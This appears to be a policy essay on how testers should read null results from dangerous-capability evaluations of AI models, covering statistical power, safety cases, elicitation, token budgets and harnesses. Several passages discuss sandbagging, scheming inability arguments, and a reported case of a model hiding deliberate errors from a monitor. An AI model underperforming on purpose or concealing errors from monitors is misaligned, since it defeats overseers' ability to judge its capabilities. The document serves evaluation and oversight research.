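Medical researchers have long had trouble interpreting studies that find no effect. *Absence of evidence is not evidence of absence* (Altman and Bland, 1995) describes a trial that compared two treatments for internal bleeding, the drug octreotide and an injection procedure called sclerotherapy. A calculation had suggested that the trial needed 1,800 patients, but it had only 100. With that number, it had a 5% chance of detecting a difference as large as the one the researchers cared about. They found no significant difference and concluded that the treatments were equally effective, although their data were compatible with a difference in cure rates of up to 20 percentage points.

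That 5% is the trial's power. Altman and Bland also describe 24 trials of drugs that dissolve blood clots after a heart attack. Only five found a significant benefit, but all 24 together showed that the drugs cut deaths by 22%. Most of the trials that found no significant benefit had missed a real effect. A trial in which novices do laboratory work with a model's help can also miss a real effect if its power is low.

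Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, shows how much power matters. Suppose that before any testing, a tester thinks there is a 20% chance that a model is above a threshold. Imagine 100 models in this position, 20 of them above the threshold and 80 below. A test with a power of 0.6 catches 12 of the 20 and misses eight. The 80 others also produce null results, so there are 88 null results in all, and eight of these 88 models (9%) are above the threshold. If the power is 0.95, the test misses only one model, and the share falls to one in 81, or 1.2%. As a formula:

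P(above, given a null result) = prior × (1 − power) / [prior × (1 − power) + (1 − prior)]

The table gives the probability that remains after a null result, for three starting beliefs and three levels of power:

| Belief before the test | Power 0.05 | Power 0.6 | Power 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4.8% | 2.1% | 0.3% |
| 20% | 19% | 9% | 1.2% |
| 50% | 49% | 29% | 4.8% |

A test as weak as the octreotide trial barely changes anyone's estimate. A strong test brings the estimates of a trusting developer and a sceptical tester much closer together, although the sceptic's is still almost 5%.

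The formula assumes that models below the threshold never succeed at the test. In practice some will, because the tasks are only stand-ins for the real danger. Kaur gives the extreme case of a test on which dangerous and acceptable models both succeed 90% of the time. A failure on that test is no evidence that a model is acceptable, even though the test detects nine in ten dangerous models.

The starting belief is also open to dispute, and there is no neutral value. After five failures, one common "uninformative" assumption gives an expected success rate of 14%, and another gives 8%. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that such assumptions can lead to conflicting advice. It also argues that using the 95% upper limit as a cautious estimate can backfire in further calculations, and that stating one's prior belief openly is better. A government tester could do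 this by writing down a probability before receiving the model.

The acceptable final probability depends on how bad each kind of mistake would be. Kaur gives the example of a regulator who considers releasing a dangerous model 100 times as bad as delaying a harmless one. This regulator should allow the release only if the odds that the model is dangerous are below 1 in 100. If the starting probability is 20%, the test needs a power of at least 0.96, so even the strong test in the table falls slightly short.

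Testers seldom know the power of their tests. A five-run test has a power of 0.95 only if a model above the threshold would succeed in 45% of runs, and its power is 0.6 if such a model would succeed in 17%. Kaur says that to find out which is closer to the truth, testers need a positive control, which is a reference model that definitely has the capability, so that they can measure how often their procedure brings it out. She writes that laboratories routinely build such models but almost never report the results.

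A good result with a control still leaves a lot of uncertainty, because the zero-success bound also applies to misses. If the procedure finds the capability in ten out of ten independent trials, the true miss rate could still be as high as 26%, which means a power of only 0.74. Establishing a power of 0.95 would take 59 trials without a miss. Some thresholds also have no obvious reference model. Anthropic has placed even its strongest models below CB-2, so testers have no suitable model on which to check a procedure for CB-2.

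A null result is still evidence that a model is below the danger threshold, and it is good evidence if the test is strong. But without an estimate of how likely the test was to detect a dangerous model, a tester cannot tell whether a null result should lower their probability that the model is dangerous from 20% to 1% or only to 19%.

### Equivalence testing

Medicine has a standard method, called equivalence testing, for showing that a difference is too small to matter. In an ordinary trial, researchers assume that there is no difference and look for evidence against this, which a small or careless study tends not to find. In equivalence testing, they choose a margin, the smallest difference that would be important in practice, and assume that the true difference is at least that large. They reject this assumption and claim equivalence only if the whole confidence interval, the range of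 values compatible with the data, lies inside the margin. A small study fails this test because its interval is too wide.

Altman and Bland use the same kind of reasoning in a later letter, *Confidence intervals illuminate absence of evidence* (2004). They criticise a trial of adenoid removal for calling the operation ineffective when the confidence interval allowed for an absolute reduction of 18% in the risk of further ear infections. A trial with enough patients can justify a negative conclusion. Burton, writing for Cochrane UK, part of a network that reviews medical evidence, notes that large reviews quite often conclude that a treatment does not work, because any remaining effect would be trivially small.

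A tester looking for a dangerous capability needs only the upper side of this method. Suppose the tester decides in advance that the smallest success rate that would matter on a set of tasks is 10%. After 30 failures and no successes, the upper limit is 9.5%, and the tester can claim that the rate is below 10%. After ten failures and no successes, the limit is 26%, and the tester can conclude only that the test was too small. These two conclusions correspond quite closely to endorsing a determination and failing to refute it. This rule is also stricter than checking whether a score is below an indicative threshold, because the upper end of the interval must be below it too.

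The method only works if someone sets the margin before seeing the results. A tester who chooses it afterwards can always pick a value just above the upper limit. For AI models, it is also unclear what the margin should be. For example, there is no obvious way to translate the wording of CB-2 into a success rate on a particular task. Equivalence testing requires the tester to commit to a margin but does not determine what it should be.

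### Forecasting rare behaviour from small samples

The calculations so far treat every failure alike, but some failures come closer to success than others. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) uses these differences to predict behaviour that has not yet appeared. For each of several hundred prompts, the researchers measure the probability that the model produces a particular harmful output, even if it never does so during the test. They then plot the ten highest probabilities on a suitable scale against the number of prompts. The points fall roughly on a straight line, which the researchers extend to estimate the highest probability in a much larger set of prompts.

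Researchers used 900 prompts to predict the worst of 90,000, and 86% of their forecasts for misuse were within a factor of ten of the true value. In their wider tests of worst-prompt forecasts, the method underestimated the risk about a third of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method.

This method is better than a bare count of failures, but a government tester could not simply adopt it. Jones and colleagues assume that later prompts resemble those in the test, but attackers adapt. They also tested forecasts only for sets of prompts up to 1,000 times larger than the sample. Most of their experiments concern short outputs, such as a sentence that names the ingredients of a poisonous gas. A model's probability of producing a given sentence is easy to calculate, but the probability is much harder to calculate for an attack that takes the model hundreds of actions and can succeed in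 many different ways.

Angell and colleagues found another way to reduce the number of attempts needed. They alter the model's internal activity so that harmful answers become common, sample from this altered version, and then give each answer less weight the more the alteration favoured it. With about 500 samples, they could estimate a rate of around one in 10,000. A tester using only a run of failures would need about 30,000 to set an upper limit that low. But the method requires access to the model's internals, and the altered version must produce the behaviour often enough to measure. This works well for refusals, because the model already has the knowledge and the alteration only has to stop it from refusing. It is less clear how to build such a version for a skill the model barely has.

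### What the formulas leave out

These results apply only to the tasks the tester tried, or to tasks drawn from the same source. As Kaur points out, failures on one kind of task, however many, put no upper limit on the success rate for another kind unless the tester can justify a link between them. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) addresses part of this problem. Its method adapts a technique for estimating the chance that the next animal a biologist sees belongs to a new species. It puts an upper limit on the chance that the next task will reveal a kind of failure not yet seen, and the limit stays valid even if the tester checks it repeatedly and stops as soon as it is low enough. But the tasks must be a random sample of the tasks people will give the model, or differ from such a sample in a known way.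 A tester can meet this condition for ordinary customers, but not for an attacker whose plans nobody knows.

Weak elicitation is a separate problem that more attempts do not solve. If a model fails 300 times with a poor set of tools, the upper limit of 1% on its success rate applies only to the model with those tools. A model that deliberately underperforms creates a similar problem, and a positive control won't necessarily reveal the underperformance, because the reference model may not have underperformed.

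The formulas also assume that attempts are independent, which they often are not. If a tester runs a model ten times on each of ten tasks, the model will tend to fail the same tasks repeatedly. Kaur uses a standard correction, which divides the number of attempts by 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ, where *m* is the number of runs per task and ρ measures how similar the results within a task are, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. With a modest ρ of 0.1, the 100 attempts count as about 53 independent ones, and the upper limit rises from 3% to about 5.5%. If the ten runs on each task always end the same way, the 100 attempts count as only ten, and the limit is 26%. Kaur also warns against counting prompts as separate trials when an expert adapts each one to the model's last answer. A hundred such prompts make up a single trial, and a second trial requires another expert to start from scratch.

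Finally, the developer may change the model after the test. Butler and Finelli treat a corrected program as a new version, so engineers must either test its reliability afresh or predict it from earlier versions. They report that removing a single bug cut one program's chance of failing on an input from 11% to 0.3%. That change was an improvement, but it shows how much one correction can alter a failure rate. If a developer trains a checkpoint further after AISI has tested it, that could make the model better at a dangerous task, and the earlier failures would no longer put a limit on its success rate.

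## What an argument that a model lacks a capability must establish

Even a precise upper limit on a model's success rate applies only to the tasks and conditions tested. To conclude that the model could not help anyone attack a power grid, a developer also has to argue that the tasks resemble such an attack and that the testers elicited the model's best performance. Researchers call this an inability argument, meaning an argument that the model could not cause the harm even with every safeguard switched off.

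An inability argument is a kind of safety case, which is a structured, evidence-backed argument that a system's risk is acceptable. The nuclear, aviation and railway industries also use safety cases. AI developers had mostly left their inability arguments implicit until *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) spelled one out for cyber attacks. Four of the paper's seven authors worked at the UK institute, so the template is probably a fair guide to what a government tester would want. Nobody could make the cyber argument about Astra now that OpenAI rates it Critical in cybersecurity, but a claim that a model is below a biology threshold requires the same steps.

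### From cyber risk down to test scores

The template starts with a broad claim and breaks it into narrower ones until test results can support them directly.

| Step | What the developer claims |
|---|---|
| Overall risk | Releasing the model poses no unacceptable cyber risk |
| Kinds of attack | The model gives no real help with known kinds of attack and poses no risk of new kinds |
| Risk scenario | It cannot raise a technical non-expert to the level of a cybersecurity apprentice in attacking critical national infrastructure |
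| Proxy tasks | It scores below the apprentice's level on exercises in finding and exploiting security flaws |
| Test setting | The exercises, the cut-offs and the way of running them reflect real attacks |
| Elicitation | The testers brought out as much as such an attacker could, and the model did not hold back |
| Scores | No recorded score was above the cut-off |

Goemans and colleagues attach "defeaters" to these claims, which are reasons why a claim might be false despite the evidence for it.

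Every attack is of either a known kind or a new kind, but nobody can design a test for a kind that nobody has thought of. The template therefore relies on the developer to watch for new kinds after release, revise the argument when one appears, and take the model offline in an emergency. The defeaters are that harm may occur before monitoring catches it, and that developers have strong commercial reasons not to withdraw a product. A tester could read the emergency plan in an afternoon, but testing can't show whether managers would carry it out.

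A risk scenario combines an attacker, a method and a target. Developers should test at least the easiest scenarios, on the reasoning that a model that can't help with the least demanding attacks is unlikely to help with harder ones. This saves a lot of work, but it assumes that what is easy for people is also easy for models. AISI found that performance varied greatly between areas of cybersecurity, which is a reason to doubt that assumption. The list of scenarios may also be incomplete because governments keep some methods of attack secret. A government tester is better placed than the developer to find these gaps because it can ask its own country's cyber specialists what is missing, which need not take more than a few days.

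The template's proxy tasks are capture-the-flag exercises, in which the model has to break into a practice system and find a hidden string of text. A computer can score these easily, but interpreting a score is harder because someone has to establish how well a non-expert and an apprentice would do with only the internet to help them. Ideally, this means running an experiment with people, although volunteers may not work under the same pressures as real attackers. Evaluators might also choose tasks that the model does badly on, especially if their employer wants to release it. A government tester can deal with that problem by bringing its own tasks. But unless it has already measured human performance on them, it probably won't have time to do so during the testing window.

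A developer can test a model working alone, working with some human guidance, or helping a person, and the results may differ. The version of the model matters too. Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues found in *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (2025) that government and other outside evaluators mostly tested models with their safeguards on, possibly because they could not get other versions. A low score from such a version may reflect refusals, so it can't support an argument that the model lacks the capability. A tester should be able to spot this problem within a day or two.

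Elicitation takes up most of the remaining effort. How much is enough depends on the attacker in the scenario. Under the most demanding standard, testers go through several rounds of new prompts, tools and fine-tuning until the set-up no longer causes any failures and further work brings little improvement. Within a few weeks, a government tester could read the transcripts and try to beat the developer's score, but it could not find out what attackers have kept secret. Goemans and colleagues point out that a state might have a private database of security flaws and could fine-tune a model on better examples than any evaluator has. They propose setting the cut-off low enough that the model would still not be dangerous if somebody elicited more capability than the testers did.

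The template also includes assumptions for which it gives no evidence. One is that ordinary under-elicitation and deliberate underperformance are the only important ways elicitation can fall short.

### How the doubts add up

When a conclusion depends on every step being true, small doubts about each step add up. In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) calculated this effect for a seven-component fragment of the cyber template. To be 95% confident in the fragment, a developer would need to be 99.3% confident in each component, since 0.993⁷ is about 0.95. With 90% confidence in each component, which many people would consider good for claims of this sort, confidence in the fragment falls to 48%.

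The calculation assumes that the components are independent and that the argument fails if any one of them does. A developer with two quite different lines of evidence for the same claim could justify more confidence than the calculation gives. The same study also estimated how likely each defeater was to hold by polling 50 copies of a small language model playing different experts. The estimates for seven of the eight defeaters were between 62% and 73%. These figures are weak evidence, because copies of one model are likely to make the same errors, and further work on the safety case might remove many of the defeaters. The calculation is more useful, because it limits how confident a government tester can be. A tester that confirms the scores and the quality of the elicitation has checked only some of the components, and it can't be more confident in the whole determination than in the weakest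 component it hasn't checked.

### Whether the tests cover every relevant ability

The template covers one scenario at a time. Balesni, Hobbhahn and colleagues (2024), in *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming*, asked what any inability argument based on tests has to assume. (Scheming means that a model covertly pursues goals its developer did not intend.) They list four assumptions:

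- The developer has identified every ability that could lead to the harm.
- The tests cover all of these abilities, or failure on the tested ones reliably predicts failure on the rest.
- The tasks are realistic enough to predict what the model would do in actual use.
- Elicitation came close to the model's best performance, or the testers know how to extrapolate to it.

The assumption that every ability has been identified is the hardest to check. A developer can consult more experts and update its list, but Balesni and colleagues say that there is no agreed procedure for making sure the list is complete. A tester who finds a missing ability has found a gap in the argument, but a tester who finds none still has to ask how good the search was, as after any null result.

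A developer can avoid listing every route to a harm if it finds a bottleneck, an ability that all the routes require, and shows that the model lacks it. OpenAI's biology tests for Astra follow this approach, with design as the hypothesised bottleneck. Google DeepMind used it in 2025 to argue that its Gemini 2.5 Pro model could not cause severe harm by scheming. According to DeepMind, a model would need both the stealth of a highly skilled human and a basic awareness of its own situation, and Gemini 2.5 Pro did not have both.

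In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) looked for ways a model could cause severe harm without stealth. They cited the faulty CrowdStrike update that crashed 8.5 million Windows machines in 2024, and the bad code deployment that sent out millions of orders in 45 minutes and lost the trading firm Knight Capital more than $460 million in 2012. Neither involved stealth, which weakens DeepMind's premise that ordinary oversight stops severe harm from all but the stealthiest models. But both were accidents, so they don't prove that a scheming model could do the same on purpose without hiding its work. The reviewers also judged that the test results gave moderate support to the claim that the model does badly on DeepMind's stealth tasks, but only weak support to the claim that it lacks the necessary stealth in actual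 use.

A team could, in principle, do this kind of checking within a testing window. The review took about four person-months, or roughly three weeks for six people working full time. But that would cover only one round of criticism, with no reply from the developer and no new tests of the model. The team would also need the developer's written argument and the reasoning behind it at the start of the window, and the reviewers found much of that reasoning missing from what DeepMind had published.

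### The case against upper limits

Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, went further and argued that tests cannot put an upper limit on a model's abilities at all. Both work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group concerned with the risks of advanced AI. They argue that a score depends on elicitation, because more training, better tools or a new way of interacting with the model could turn failures into successes. In their view, testers have no principled way to tell whether they have reached the best possible performance, and more testing of the same kind would not solve this problem.

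A model can learn from material in its prompt. A model that narrowly fails at every part of a dangerous task might therefore learn what it is missing from a few documents that a user supplies. If so, its failures on the separate parts would wrongly suggest that it cannot do the whole task.

*Frontier Lag* (2026) makes a related but milder point, treating a capability claim with no account of the elicitation as a claim about a testing configuration. A tester can address this fairly easily by publishing the conditions with the result. Barnett and Thiergart's objection would remain, because a full description of the conditions doesn't show how much better the model would do under others.

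There are several replies to this objection, and they do not work equally well for every threshold.

### What attackers can elicit

Barnett and Thiergart accept an important exception to their own argument. If the worry is that people will misuse a model, testers only need to find the capabilities those people could find, not the model's absolute limit. Testers can have advantages over attackers, such as a version of the model that does not refuse requests and permission to fine-tune it. These advantages disappear if someone steals the model or the developer publishes it, because attackers would then have the same access and much more time. Barnett and Thiergart thought that testers could meet the conditions in principle, but that the evaluations of 2024 fell well short.

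In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind adopt a similar standard, saying that elicitation should match what a motivated bad actor would do. They consider requiring evaluators to put in more effort than the attacker, but call this probably too conservative and a poor use of resources. They leave open how much effort is enough. Their view may be reasonable for a developer with many risks to manage, but it is incomplete for a tester who wants to endorse a determination. A tester who has tried less hard than the attacker needs some other reason to think that the attacker would fail.

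This reply seems strong for amateur attackers, because specialists working for a few weeks with a helpful-only model very likely bring out more of its capabilities than an amateur could. The reply is much weaker for states and well-funded groups. Barnett and Thiergart considered these groups less of a concern as long as models did not greatly exceed human abilities, because the groups might find it easier to do the work themselves. That is less reassuring now that Anthropic says an unprotected Mythos 5 can significantly help well-resourced actors.

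Most of the determinations that still matter for the strongest models are difficult. Anthropic and OpenAI already treat Mythos 5 and Astra as above the lower biology thresholds. The remaining disputes are over CB-2 and the Critical level, where the relevant users include experts and well-resourced teams.

OpenAI's High threshold for self-improvement depends on how much the company's own researchers can get out of a model. No one has more practice at this than they do, so a government tester is unlikely to elicit more in a few weeks. But Barnett and Thiergart point out that a model acting on its own against its developer might use abilities that its human testers never discovered, so the reply about misuse does not apply to that threat.

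### How wide a margin has to be

Testers can also make up for imperfect elicitation if the model scores far enough below the threshold, but even a large gap may not be enough. Barnett and Thiergart describe a case in which GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model, at first exploited 5% of the buffer overflows (a common type of memory error) in a public benchmark. Other researchers then ran the same model with better supporting software, and it exploited 71% in one attempt and all of them when it could try several times. If a developer had set a cut-off of 50% on this benchmark, the first result would have wrongly placed the model well below it.

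An invented example shows what a sufficient margin might look like. The cut-off is again 50%, but the model now fails all 300 independent tasks, even after testers have fine-tuned it and given it good tools. By the zero-success bound, its success rate under those conditions is probably no more than about 1%. A twentyfold improvement, like GPT-4 Turbo's from 5% to 100%, would raise that limit to 20%, still well below the cut-off. If there were only 100 tasks and the model failed them all, the limit would be 3%. The same improvement would raise it to 60%, so the margin would be too narrow.

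This multiplication is only a rough guide, and nobody knows whether twentyfold is the most a model could gain. It also makes sense only because the testers had already supplied good tools. If the model had failed all 300 tasks because it could not run a program and inspect the result, a single new tool could have raised its score from zero to almost any level.

Some real margins are much smaller. Astra would cross the cut-off on OpenAI's virus-shell test if its score improved by about 14%, so even modest under-elicitation could make it wrongly appear to be below the cut-off.

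Developers also use margins to allow for progress in later models. Shah and colleagues explain that a developer can't run its tests constantly, so it sets an early pass mark. A model that reaches the mark should still be some months, or some amount of extra computing power, away from the threshold, which gives the developer time to prepare protections. A developer that also relies on this margin to cover weak elicitation in today's test is using the same margin twice. Barnett and Thiergart doubt that early warnings are reliable, because the dangerous ability could appear at the same time as the warning sign.

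### What fine-tuning adds

If a model still fails at similar tasks after testers train it on correct solutions, it is more likely to lack the ability. Such fine-tuning also helps against deliberate underperformance, or sandbagging. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black et al., 2025) used it to recover hidden performance from sandbagging models that testers could not reliably identify within a time limit.

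This matters more now than in 2024, when Goemans and colleagues considered it very unlikely that existing models were capable of such deception. OpenAI has since found that Astra, when instructed to, could hide most of its deliberate errors from a monitor.

According to Balesni and colleagues, fine-tuning works as a check only if the model cannot resist the training, and the solutions it trains on come from someone at least as capable as the model and use a method that suits it. For example, a model might solve physics problems better by simulation than by algebra. If testers train it only on algebraic solutions, it may stop using simulation, and its score may underestimate what it can do.

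On long tasks, the model's own actions can also lead it into situations that the training examples didn't cover. And as Barnett and Thiergart point out, nobody can supply examples of an undiscovered kind of attack. So fine-tuning can give a tester good grounds for endorsement when the task is well understood and human experts can demonstrate it, but much weaker grounds when the threshold is about replacing the best experts, since few people could write the examples. Even for well-understood tasks, a government tester would probably have to prepare the examples before the testing window opened.

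### Building protections for a stronger model

A developer can also accept that its tests give only a lower bound on the model's capabilities, and build protections for a model somewhat more capable than the tests showed. Barnett and Thiergart agree that protections must go beyond the capabilities testers have seen, but add that nobody can be certain how far.

A developer can add protections even when it judges a model to be below the danger threshold. Anthropic did something like this when it launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked, although it had placed the model below CB-2. Even if a government tester could not confirm that such a model is below the threshold, it could say that the protections would hold up fairly well if the model turned out to be above it. This is easier to investigate than a missing ability because testers can attack protections directly. But the developer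 has to pay for extra protections that a below-threshold determination would normally let it avoid.

### When a success proves less than it seems

A success is firmer evidence than a failure, but it also has limits. Barnett and Thiergart say that if a model correctly answers 60% of a sample of questions from a cybersecurity set, testers can expect a similar score on other questions from that set. The score may be a much weaker guide to how the model would perform in real attacks, because those are not drawn from the set.

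The model may also have seen the answers before, as with the flaw that Astra recalled in one of OpenAI's tests. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) lists such contamination among the reasons tests can overstate practical performance. It also distinguishes completing a task once from completing it reliably, and from being in a position to cause the harm that worries people.

Thresholds are also often vague. Shah and colleagues give the example of a model that "meaningfully" increases an amateur's ability to cause severe harm by helping them build a biological weapon. Before testing for this, evaluators have to decide how large an increase is meaningful and which weapons count. Running the whole test would also be unethical, so they might instead check whether the model can help an amateur pass a multiple-choice exam on making a pathogen.

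Such an exam might be quite good at ruling out danger but poor at proving it. If an attacker could not succeed without the knowledge the exam covers, a model that really lacks that knowledge won't provide the help they need. But a model that passes may still be unable to help with the laboratory work. Few proxy tasks can both support and refute a determination that a model lacks a dangerous capability, because supporting it requires a task the attacker cannot do without, and refuting it requires one that is enough, or nearly enough, to make the harm possible.

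A tester can therefore often show that a developer's argument has failed without showing that its conclusion is false. For example, Mythos 5 scored so high on Anthropic's old research tests that the tests could no longer rule out its ability to replace the company's researchers, but the scores did not show that it had this ability.

Within a few weeks, a tester can make a model's success more convincing by repeating the test on problems written after the model's training data ends and measuring how often the model succeeds. Showing that real people could use the ability to cause harm usually takes longer. Whether the tester needs to show this depends on the developer's default. If the developer applies stronger protections whenever it cannot rule out the capability, the tester only needs to show that the argument for inability fails.

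## How results change with time, compute and tools

The GPT-4 Turbo case showed that better software can turn most of a model's failures into successes. Researchers have since studied this more systematically by giving the same model more time, more computing power or different tools and recording how its results change. A tester can use their measurements to judge how likely a model that fails at one level of effort is to succeed at a higher one.

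### Larger budgets

AISI warned in its July 2026 briefing, *More compute, more capability*, that tests with small computing budgets can understate what models can do, especially newer ones. AISI counts the budget in tokens, the words and word fragments that a model reads and writes while working on a task.

*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) describes the experiments behind the briefing. They used 12 Anthropic and OpenAI models from April 2025 to April 2026. Ten of the models attempted 71 capture-the-flag hacking exercises, five times each, with up to 50 million tokens per attempt. Six attempted problems from other fields. When a model's working text grew too long, the software replaced the older part with a summary so the model could continue. Models could also submit more than one answer, and in the hacking exercises they were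 told whether they had succeeded.

Outside cybersecurity, how much a larger budget helped varied widely. The first budget in each row is either typical of published tests or at the top of their usual range.

| Problems | Budget in tokens | Average gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Expert-level mathematics (FrontierMath) | 1 million to 10 million | 11.7 |
| Specialist knowledge (Humanity's Last Exam) | 64,000 to 5 million | 11.9 |
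| Command-line work (TerminalBench) | 7.3 million to 10 million | 1.3 |
| Software engineering (SWE-Bench Pro) | 16 million to 30 million | 0.3 |
| Medical conversations (HealthBench) | 16,000 to 10 million | 0.3 |

The mathematics figure comes from only 12 problems and varies widely between models. The usual budgets already seem nearly large enough for the software problems, at least with this way of running the models.

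In the hacking exercises, all ten models were still improving when they reached 50 million tokens. McFadyen and colleagues count a model as still improving if, at the pace of the last doubling of the budget, a tenfold increase would add at least one percentage point to its success rate. With 355 attempts per model, two successes in the second half of the budget are enough to meet this standard. So none of the models had clearly reached a limit, but some may have had little room left to improve.

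Models solved about 8% of the exercises from the AI Security Institute (AISI) only when they had more than 10 million tokens. For years AISI's usual limit had been 2.5 million. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026) explains that the institute keeps this limit to compare models over time, and knows that it understates what they can do. AISI used the same limit in July to compare open and closed models. The limit is reasonable for ranking models, but a low score under it is poor evidence that a model is below a danger threshold.

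AISI also estimates how long a task can be, in human expert time, before a model's success rate drops below 80%. For the strongest models, the estimate was about two hours with 2.5 million tokens and about 14 hours with 50 million. The longest exercise in the suite was 12 hours as of May, so the second figure is partly an extrapolation. But even a much smaller increase could move a model across a threshold.

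One likely reason for the difference is that longer tasks take more tokens. For each of 78 hacking exercises and 211 software tasks, AISI looked for the successful attempt that used the fewest tokens. These attempts took thousands of tokens for tasks that would take a person a minute, and millions for tasks that would take an hour. On the same trend, a week of work would take billions. AISI cautions that individual tasks vary a lot around this trend and that it has checked only these two fields. If the trend holds, a tester who allows 100 million tokens for a job that would take a specialist a week may see every model fail, including models that could do the job with more tokens.

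Money is probably not the main obstacle to running short exercises with larger token budgets. AISI and Irregular, a security company, had each tested larger token budgets a few months earlier. According to AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* (March 2026), an attempt with a limit of 50 million tokens cost about $10 on average and always less than $60. At that average, five attempts at each of 71 exercises would cost about $3,550.

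AISI also found that each doubling of the token budget raised the success rate by about the same amount. In its example, a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens might succeed 30% of the time with 50 million. If a developer had set its cut-off at 20%, the model would fall below it with the smaller budget and above it with the larger one. On the same trend, the model would reach 50% at about 650 million tokens, or roughly $130 per attempt at AISI's average price. The trend has to level off somewhere, but a tester who stops at 2 million tokens cannot know where.

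### A network attack in 32 steps

AISI's simulation The Last Ones is closer to a real attack than the short exercises. The model has to complete 32 steps to take over a company network, a task AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* gives the results from April 2026, when models could use up to 100 million tokens per attempt. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, in 3 of 10 attempts, and completed 22 steps on average. Claude Opus 4.6 came second with an average of 16. In May, AISI reported that a newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview finished in 6 of 10 attempts.

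No model completed the simulation with fewer than 30 million tokens. A tester who stopped every attempt at 10 million would have seen Mythos Preview fail every time, no matter how many attempts they ran. After 100 failures, the zero-success bound would have given an upper limit of 3% on its success rate. That limit would have been correct for attempts of 10 million tokens, but the model's success rate with 100 million was far higher.

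Counting completed steps would have given a tester some warning, because the count was still rising with the budget. Partial progress is therefore worth recording even when the threshold concerns only complete attacks. Opus 4.6 never finished in ten attempts, but it got halfway on average, and models were still making progress at 100 million tokens. Its ten failures would support a claim that it rarely finishes under these conditions, but would only weakly support a claim that it cannot finish.

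AISI's second simulation, Cooling Tower, involves industrial control systems. In April, Mythos Preview could not complete it. AISI noted at the time that the model got stuck in the ordinary office-computer sections, so the failure was weak evidence about its ability to attack the industrial equipment behind them. A tester with only that checkpoint might have reported no sign that the model could attack such a system. About a month later, AISI reported that the newer checkpoint had completed Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts.

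The newer checkpoint may well be stronger, as AISI concluded, but these counts are too small to prove it. If the two checkpoints had been equally good at The Last Ones, a gap as large as 3 against 6 would have appeared by chance more than a third of the time. The Cooling Tower result is somewhat stronger evidence. Assuming that AISI also gave the earlier checkpoint ten attempts, and that the two were equally good, all three successes would have gone to the newer one by chance about 11% of the time. The earlier failure could have come from a weaker checkpoint, bad luck, or both. Either way, a tester who had used that failure to endorse a determination would have been wrong about the model a month later.

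CAISI has used the same simulation to assess Kimi K3, a Chinese model. NIST reports that Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the most cyber-capable American models. This is good evidence that Kimi K3 is behind them. But its average is close to Opus 4.6's, and comparing it with stronger models doesn't show how far it could get with more tokens or better tools.

Success in these simulations is also limited evidence. The networks had no active defenders, and models were not penalized for setting off alarms, so AISI said it could not be sure that Mythos Preview could attack a well-defended system.

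### Astra's long runs

OpenAI tested a model, Astra, against well-defended software by giving it the source code of a widely used browser and asking it to find and exploit unknown flaws. Astra could delegate work to up to 64 subordinate agents. Human experts watched for safety and checked the results, but OpenAI did not let them offer ideas.

Astra produced its first working attack after 29 hours. The experts then found that the copy of the browser it had attacked lacked some of the protections in the public version. They asked Astra to adapt its attack to the public version, and it succeeded after another 12 hours. In a separate test on an operating system, Astra succeeded within 12 hours.

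OpenAI would have had a null result if it had stopped the browser test after a full day, and a success only against the weaker copy if it had stopped after 40 hours. A developer could fairly have argued that this success was not enough for the Critical threshold, which concerns hardened systems. Testers also cannot treat 41 hours as a safe length for future tests, because this was one run against one browser and another run might have needed twice as long.

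*Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the outside tester Irregular, reports that Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges on real software and hardware, compared with 34 for its predecessor. Astra solved none of the challenges in the hardest category, and Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. Someone with only these results might have disagreed with OpenAI and placed Astra below Critical.

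It is hard to say how much of the disagreement comes from time, because Irregular kept the model off the public internet while OpenAI gave it web access, and they used different targets. Irregular also presented its finding only as a limit on the capabilities it had observed. An outside group can run a large, competent evaluation and still miss the decisive result.

OpenAI needed much less time for its initial finding that it could not rule out the Critical level. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), a few days of new evaluations and expert assessments were enough. Evaluations of that length would fit into almost any testing window.

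### One model, two scores

In another test of Astra, the harness mattered more than time or tokens. A harness is the software that passes information between a model and a test. ARC-AGI-3 is a harmless set of small games with unexplained rules, all of which people can solve. ARC Prize, which runs it, tested Astra with two harnesses and published both scores on the same day. Astra scored 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with the other.

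ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains the difference. In the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter preserves the model's own reasoning from one request to the next and condenses long conversations, using features that OpenAI designed for its models. ARC Prize also varied how much reasoning the model did:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
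|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

The Standard scores rise by about 21, 16, 5 and 3 points with each successive increase in effort from the low setting. The settings are not equal steps in computing power, but a tester who saw only these scores could easily have concluded that Astra was levelling off in the sixties. With the other harness, Astra scored 96.7% even with reasoning turned off. The best result also cost less than the best Standard run, at about $19,000 compared with $26,000.

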